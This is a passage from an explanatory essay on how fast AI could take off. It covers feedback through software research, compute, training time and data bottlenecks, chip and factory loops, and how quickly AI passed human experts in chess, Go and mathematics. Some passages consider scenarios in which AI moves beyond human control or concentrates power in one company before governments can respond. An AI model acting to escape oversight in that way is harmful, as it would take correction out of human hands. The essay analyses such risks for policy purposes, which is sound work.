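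Davidson's position seems the most reasonable on the public evidence. METR's finding makes a very weak loop hard to believe, but one would also expect a single measured doubling from a large jump with r slightly below 1.

### How soon anyone could tell the difference

In the accelerating example, the pace of progress doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches ten times the original after 17. A government that waited for the pace to clearly double would have seven or eight months before it reached ten times the original. In practice it would have less time, because a measurement like METR's compares averages over many months and has a wide margin of error. After the first doubling in the example, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as at the start, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

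Rules based on the size of training runs would help little. Forethought warned in 2025 that rapid software progress would quickly make such rules outdated. That seems to have begun, since by Kaplan's figures some Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them.

A limit based on ability would not require anyone to know r in advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. If progress accelerated, companies would reach the next limit sooner and have to stop there. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures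 in response but also described drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became much better at AI research.

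## Limits from experiments, training time and missing skills

The number r measures whether extra research labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, months to train each new model, data to train it on, and people to do whatever AI can't yet do. A shortage of any of these could slow a takeoff even if r were well above 1.

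### Compute for experiments

A researcher who thinks of a better training method usually has to test it by training models with and without it. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same chips, each would get a thousandth as much compute. They might make up for this by designing experiments more carefully, or by discarding bad ideas before testing them.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is high, a company short of compute can use extra thinking instead. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers. The table gives a made-up case in which labour and compute start out equally important and only labour grows:

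| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 320,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a fixed limit. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could start an explosion without AI, which seems unlikely.

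Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, wages, the price of chip time and the compute used for research. Chip time became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies responded by using much more compute per employee. This suggests that compute and staff are probably good substitutes, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

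But the companies may have had another reason to buy compute. Their largest training runs were growing enormously, and if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve, each useful experiment also needed more compute every year. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many near-full-size experiments a company could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

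The two models still gave very different answers when Whitfill and Wu varied the data, for example by using only DeepMind's, which had the most reliable wage figures. The first model's optimistic result also depended on how they calculated chip prices. With a different method, it gave a σ of 0.89, just below the dividing line.

The pessimistic result has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they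 would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The most obvious way around the problem is to run small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But to remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at making such predictions from ever smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. For that number to keep growing, a ten-thousandth would have to become good enough, and then a hundred-thousandth. More efficient algorithms don't raise the number in the second model, because they improve the experiments and the full-size run by the same proportion.

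Some ideas also work only in large training runs. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if algorithms improved only half as fast when training compute stopped growing, r would halve. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.6 to 0.95, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

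Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that work without more compute. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't settle the matter, because its compute was still growing.

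### Training time

A better training method has no effect until a developer trains a model with it. Leading training runs can take three months or more. In 2025, Epoch AI found that they had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months by around 2027 and then stop lengthening, because longer runs would not be worthwhile. Faster software progress should favour shorter runs, since a model would be out of date sooner after its training began.

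AI improves in steps that can each last months, and Ord calls the time a step takes the generation time. He argues that most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave out this delay and treat AI as improving continuously, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most people to notice.

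The steps matter because continuous models often predict infinite ability after a fixed time, such as 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example. AI would need infinitely many rounds of improvement within that time. If every round takes at least three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite improvements give a finite result, however large they are.

Growth can therefore head to infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and shrinks fast enough. In this example, the first round takes 12 months:

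| Rounds completed | Total time if each round takes half as long as the last | Total time if round n takes 12/n months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 10 | just under 24 months | 35 months |
| 100 | just under 24 months | 62 months |
| 1,000 | just under 24 months | 90 months |

If each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, and the first takes 12 months, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If round n instead takes 12/n months, the rounds still become arbitrarily short, but the total time grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the total be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

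The only other requirement is that ability must not level off. Even small gains in each round would be enough if the rounds shortened quickly. But if the rounds shortened too slowly, an AI's ability would not become infinite in a finite time, even if each round multiplied it by a larger factor than the last.

Ord also shows how easily people could misread the early data. Suppose AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage stays constant, and in the usual economic models it would mean that ability becomes infinite by some date. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would be finite at every date, though it would reach about 310 times its starting level after a year and 80 million times after two. Ord thinks this kind of growth is the default when feedback comes in steps.

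He expects the generation time to reach a minimum eventually, so that an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The generation time falls and the rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and AI improves at a steady but much higher rate.
4. Improvement slows as AI approaches some limit, and the curve flattens.

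Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last, and successive generations take eight months, four, two and one. If they kept getting shorter at that rate, ability would become infinite at 16 months. If no generation could take less than one month, ability would be only 32 times its starting level at 16 months, but it would pass 65,000 times at 27 months, less than a year later than it would have without the minimum.

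The level at which the curve flattens is just as uncertain. Ord notes that an explosion might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, all of which could be far below the limits of intelligence. Different explosions might also stop at different levels. But a takeoff doesn't need any of the more extreme curves, because if AI sped up progress tenfold and kept it at that rate, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

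### How much retraining would delay a takeoff

Developers could shorten training runs by giving up some of the gains from better software. Whenever training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow progress. In its middle case, software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time uses up one more doubling, so each doubling of the pace takes six doublings of quality instead of five, a delay of about 20%. In a very fast explosion, where the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of quality, it would take two.

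This calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. If AI took over the research suddenly, while training still took months, the delay would be much longer. Forethought also simulated that case, starting with software that doubles in efficiency roughly every month. The table gives the time until ability becomes infinite in the simulation:

| Doublings of software quality needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
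|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought calls this a rough research note. Ord's argument implies that the infinite endpoints are unrealistic if training runs have a minimum length. The differences between the columns are more useful. Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long but doesn't stop it. With three-month training runs, Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely.

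Companies could avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Forethought's simulation leaves out these gains. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such gains could go without a new model.

### Data that people haven't written

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can score. The Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these tasks to video games that a model can replay, trying every possible combination of moves to raise its score.

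In a 2026 analysis, Forethought considered whether a shortage of data could stop an intelligence explosion, and was sceptical. Better software can partly mean getting the same ability from less data, so a shortage matters less as software improves. Forethought took two other problems more seriously.

One limit is that AI would run out of experts to learn from. Companies now pay skilled people to demonstrate their work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to imitate. Once AI is better than the bankers, it will have to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. That is possible but takes a lot of compute.

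The other problem is that models would have little material from which to learn a new method. Today's models understand the Transformer from a huge number of human-written explanations and programs, and none of these would exist for a replacement invented by an AI. Present models need many examples to learn something well, so a few AI-written papers would not teach the next model much. An AI that matched human researchers on the old methods could do worse than them on its own inventions. Forethought calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

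Forethought argues that these problems would lengthen every step of an intelligence explosion by roughly the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, lengthening each by 50% would make them 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so progress would still accelerate.

The conclusion depends on the penalty staying about the same from step to step. In the example, each step is a quarter shorter than the last, so the acceleration would disappear if the factor by which data problems lengthen a step grew by a third each time. New methods might become harder to learn as they move further from anything people have written. But Forethought expects AI to become better at learning from a few examples, which would eventually remove the need for that material.

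### The last tasks that need people

Suppose researchers spend a tenth of their time deciding which problems matter, and AI learns to do everything else 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research can't go more than ten times as fast until AI can choose problems too. The overall speed depends on the share of the work AI can do:

| Share of the work AI can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
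| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The last 1% adds about as much speed as the other 99%. A single missing skill could therefore prevent most of an acceleration, which would then happen very quickly once AI systems gained that skill.

Real research is more flexible than this, because a team can partly make up for poor choices by running more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models some of this flexibility, but it still assumes that extra work on one task can't fully replace work on another. Making AI cheaper to run adds labour only to the tasks AI can already do, while making it more capable also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

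Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem within the software. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%. The total cost falls by just under half, which almost doubles training efficiency, but further work on the cheaper process achieves very little. Progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking is easy, as in making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. The doubling METR measured at Anthropic could be a spurt of this kind.

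The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with human ones, and a study that found weaknesses in how AI chose ideas and carried them out. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

The tasks that need close human attention may be disappearing quickly, though. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. They also cite a theoretical study that found hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if software and hardware research are both automated fast enough. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard, or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

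### Narrow skill and broad ability

AI research suits AI unusually well, because a program can often measure whether a change has worked. In biology, getting an answer may take months of laboratory tests. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed in fields with no clear way to score an answer, even with unlimited computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at tasks such as running a hospital. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they imagine old puzzles in mathematics being solved while progress in messier fields remains slow.

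Faster progress in only some fields would not by itself produce superintelligence, but it could still be dangerous. For example, Chan and colleagues say AI might become superhuman at hacking early, although they also think uneven progress would give society more time to respond.

Narrow skill might also produce broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover a much better way to learn from few examples. Forethought expects something like this to happen. In its scenario, an AI becomes superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and designs a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather enough data for most jobs in a few months.

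Forethought's main evidence is that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, for example, and it also works for images and sound. This is a good reason to expect that a better method would be widely useful, but it is weaker evidence that an AI with narrow skills could find one.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

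Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

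Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need new concepts. The interviewees explained the split in several ways. People inside the companies see new models first and their managers encourage them to discuss these questions, while academic culture rewards scepticism. Some pointed out that the companies attract believers and have financial reasons to exaggerate. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if its members had reached their views independently.

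The sample was also small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through published papers, workshops and personal recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI existed. One company researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was perhaps five doublings away, at about four months each, which would put it in spring 2027. METR's latest figures, a 27-hour time horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, point to about January 2027, slightly earlier.

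### Which limits could stop a takeoff

A shortage of compute could stop a takeoff driven by software alone if useful experiments had to grow with the largest training runs, or if most new ideas worked only in larger runs. Progress would then depend on how fast companies could get more chips. A skill that AI could not learn would also keep AI from reaching superintelligence, though research might still go ten times as fast as before.

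Training time would only make a takeoff longer, and the same is probably true of data. In Forethought's simulation, 100-day training runs lengthen the fastest takeoff from about six weeks to four and a half months, and the slowest from eight months to more than two years.

Long training runs would also give people a regular chance to test each model before it helped build the next. They would lose much of that chance if companies switched to improving one model continuously. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which could show the loop getting shorter before its effects were obvious.

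Missing skills are a less dependable source of delay, because progress could speed up suddenly when AI learned the last of them. A government that counted on this delay would need to know which research tasks people still did at each company. It might not be able to tell from the companies' products. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models in-house once the models could do AI research.

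## Feedback through chips and factories

If a shortage of computing power stopped a software-driven takeoff, AI could still help supply more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought study by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), describes two ways this could happen. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots make more of them. Both loops speed up AI research even if the software stays the same, because a company with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more AI researchers.

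### Better chips

One cycle of the chip technology loop goes as follows:

1. AI finds a better chip design, a better manufacturing process or a better machine for making chips. People now do this work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch firm that makes machines for chip factories.
2. The factories adopt the improvement.
3. They print enough of the new chips to matter.
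4. AI companies use the chips to train and run better AI, which then works on the next improvement.

A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but the first batches add little to the chips already in use. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips grew at the same rate, factories would need about a year to make as many chips as they had made in all the years before. An AI company could benefit sooner by using a larger share of the new chips for its biggest training runs.

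New machines take longer, because ASML has to build them and the factories have to install them. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Chip engineers often learn their skills from more experienced engineers, so AI companies have little of that knowledge to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and many of the experiments are physical.

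Chip companies have nevertheless begun to use AI agents. Nvidia is using them to speed up its chip engineering (Burt, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*, 2026). Nvidia's own processors are also used in this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), so the company is using its current chips to help design later ones. In September 2026, Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, introduced a platform with seven specialised agents and planned a general release by the end of the year (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

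Product launches are weak evidence of how much time agents save. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% on a chip-design test released by Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents. ChipAgents made the test deliberately hard, so agents may already do much of the routine work despite the low score. But the score suggests that they were still far from being able to do the whole job.

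The loop is still far from its limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold with the present kind of chip and a millionfold in total. The larger figure assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. A millionfold gain would equal six years of progress at the recent pace.

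### More chips

In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. The extra chips lead to better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. Each new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate this work last because it involves so many physical tasks. They wrote in 2025 that robotics had advanced relatively slowly.

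Once robots could do every step of building robots and factories, doubling the number of robots would double what they could build in the same time. That would be enough for exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots would speed up that growth. Scarce raw materials could slow it, although in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

Available energy limits how far chip production can grow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold with all the energy the sun emits. At one doubling a year, the 100,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

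| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three feedback loops. They call these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation and conflict. Acceleration means only that each step takes less time than the one before. If one step took ten years and the next took eight, progress would be accelerating but far too slow for a fast takeoff.

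The eventual speed could be much higher. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could one day double daily, compared with about every three months recently. Part of their argument is that a population of fruit flies, and so its total number of brains, can double in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a computer that can might take longer to make. The comparison also doesn't show how long people or AI would need to invent a factory that could double its output that fast.

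### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff tried in the 1980s to estimate how fast feedback through hardware could be. Ord credits him with the idea behind Chalmers's speed explosion, in which AI does the research behind Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips doubling in power every couple of years, and runs on the chips it designs. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before:

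2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model with different figures. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that someone had to buy the machines that ran the artificial researchers. Once these researchers matched the capacity of all human computer scientists, total research effort would have doubled, so the cost of computing would halve in two years.

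The time from that point to infinity depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human field at the starting price, the model reached infinity in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, it took 11 years, and with a hundredth, it took more than 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like these usually mean the equations no longer hold. He still thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

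The four-year series doesn't account for chips getting harder to improve. Because of that difficulty, semiconductor research effort rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. Chips that doubled every two years would have doubled about 21 times over the same period. That is five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same as the historical figure that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give. At that rate, each doubling of speed needs about 15% more research than the last, and the series adds up to about four years and eight months instead of four years.

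The historical effort also included laboratories and equipment, which AI can't supply by thinking faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore expect a lower return from research labour alone, though probably still more than one doubling for each doubling of labour.

Manufacturing time is a bigger problem for the series. Suppose that designing a new chip takes one year of the first two-year cycle, while making and installing the chips takes the other. Faster chips shorten the design work but not the manufacturing:

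| Doublings completed | Increase in speed | Total time in the original series | Total time if manufacturing always takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4-fold | 3 years | 3½ years |
| 3 | 8-fold | 3½ years | 4¾ years |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | just under 4 years | 12 years |

After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the chips in the last column are only four times as fast as at the start. Progress then settles at about one doubling a year, twice the old pace.

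The designers might do better by making larger improvements in each cycle, since the fixed year limits how often chips improve but not how much. If they thought a thousand times as fast, they could plan several generations ahead and have the factory make only the last. But they would have to get several generations of changes right without making the intermediate chips, which would be difficult if they needed physical tests to find mistakes.

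The year of manufacturing also assumes that the factory and its equipment already exist. To expand production greatly, chipmakers would need more lithography machines, and their suppliers would need more of the machines that make the parts. Expanding this whole chain takes much longer than assembling the last pieces of a factory. If a company doubled its stock of chips every year and each chip used as much power as before, its electricity supply would also have to double every year, and power stations and grid connections take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and wider economic growth as possible limits on future computing.

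Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that the slowest step need not limit the overall speed. AI would make the quick improvements first, and the resulting better AI would find ways to shorten the slow steps. This is plausible where the delay comes from poor planning or a shortage of skilled workers. It is less convincing for physical processes with a minimum duration, such as the hardening of concrete in a new factory.

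### Partial automation in several loops at once

Each loop described so far involves AI doing all of one kind of work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy and finds that partial automation can also lead to explosive growth, because the loops reinforce one another.

Two weak loops can cross the threshold together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI does half of software research. Each doubling of effective compute then leads, through better software, to another 0.6 of a doubling. This loop fades by itself, because the next rounds bring only 0.36 and 0.22. Suppose AI also does a tenth of chip research, so each doubling leads to another 0.5 of a doubling through better chips. This loop would also fade by itself, but with both loops running, each doubling leads to 1.1 more, so growth speeds up.

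A tenth of chip research can matter this much because chip research has historically had such high returns. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

In the model, companies can also spend part of the extra income from AI-driven output on more chips and research. Spending on AI has already been rising very quickly, and the column cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That growth depended on investors and companies' existing income, whereas in the model AI's own output would pay for it.

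If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, the model's threshold for explosive growth would be only 13%. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is above the threshold, but it covers only the company's own research, while the threshold applies to every sector, including farms, hospitals and building sites.

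The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that the remaining human tasks never hold back total output. If they did, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off unless AI learned new tasks quickly enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They also point out that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

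In a more aggressive simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Even six years would be slow for a fast takeoff, though most of the growth on such a curve would come near the end. The model is good evidence that studying the software loop alone could underestimate the total feedback, but much weaker evidence that an explosion is close.

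### How chips and factories would change the response window

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology don't accelerate progress by themselves, and growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It speeds up as robots build factories, until effective compute doubles within months or less. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows, and the chip feedback loops take over later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before anyone notices a slowdown.

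The gradual scenario would give people years to respond, and much of the evidence would be visible because chip factories and power stations are much harder to hide than a new training method. Governments could track machine orders, construction and grid connections without access to any company's unreleased models. They might still struggle to tell AI-driven growth from an ordinary investment boom, since computing power was already doubling every seven months. AI's work on chip design would also be harder to see than the factories.

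Feedback through chips and factories would also spread control more widely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think an explosion in software alone would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. Better chips would also require firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, so several governments could slow the process by restricting supplies. A huge expansion of factories would bring in mining, construction and energy companies, and might favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. With so many countries involved, no single one could easily take control, but they would find it harder to agree on a halt.

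In the rapid scenario, these advantages would come too late, because AI could be far beyond human control before the first new factory opened. The risk in the bumpy scenario is that people might mistake the slowdown in software for the end of the takeoff. If the AI were still controllable then, they could have months or years to test it and decide how much new chip capacity to allow before growth picked up again.

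## How quickly AI passed human experts in chess, Go and mathematics

A takeoff could also be fast without a feedback loop, even if people still did all the research. If AI improves at a steady pace and the best human experts are only slightly better than ordinary ones, AI will pass the best soon after it catches up with the rest. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps arguments about AI risk, therefore treats a sudden jump in ability around human level separately from an intelligence explosion.

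AI has already passed people in chess, Go and one part of mathematics. The dates give an idea of how wide the human range is in each:

| Level reached | Chess | Go | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1967 | Late 2000s | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| Expert | 1983 | October 2015 | Late 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Best human | 1997 | March 2016 | Autumn 2026 |
| Clearly past | About 2005 | 2017 | November 2026, for solving open problems |

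The levels are partly a matter of definition, especially in mathematics, which has no world champion to beat.

### Chess: four decades

In 1967 MIT's chess program Mac Hack began playing in human tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player. A machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½, which suggests it was at most slightly better than he was. The gap was obvious by 2005, when a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, 5½ to ½.

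Chess programs took 30 years to improve from club level to champion level, and about eight more to clearly surpass human champions. Much of the improvement came from faster computers, which could search more moves ahead.

Chess programs have kept improving since passing human experts. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes test results for Stockfish, a leading free program, on unchanged hardware, so the gains come only from better software. Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. A player rated 675 points above an opponent should score about 98%. But a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs, so none of this progress fed back into the research.

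### Go: under two years from expert to superhuman

A Go player has far more possible moves at each turn than a chess player, so Go programs could not rely on looking ahead the way chess programs did. They reached a good amateur level only in the late 2000s. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by 4 to 1. In early 2017 an improved version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May of that year AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3 to 0.

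AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead and choose better moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of the game. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better games to learn from.

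AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had won the 60 online games. DeepMind then applied the method to chess, and its AlphaZero program passed Stockfish after four hours of training.

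These training times exclude the years of research DeepMind did on Go before it found a method that needed only three days. The training was a kind of feedback loop, but it improved one player whose design stayed fixed.

Go programs were still unreliable after they became far better than human players on average. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

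### Mathematics: from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems five years ago. High-school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

Specialised systems were ahead of general ones. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported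 a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 for a general language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Research mathematics came next, though an early claim of success was mistaken. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Binder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that mathematicians had already solved them, but few people knew because the problems were so obscure. By the end of that year AI could solve extremely hard problems that Epoch AI had designed for top experts, though these had known answers.

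The first major new results came in spring 2026, including one on Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results significant and autonomous. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. The company estimated that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its normal prices (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

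On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that certain points where a function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians knew that the points lay inside the strip, but they had ruled out only a narrowing sliver at its edges. OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip.

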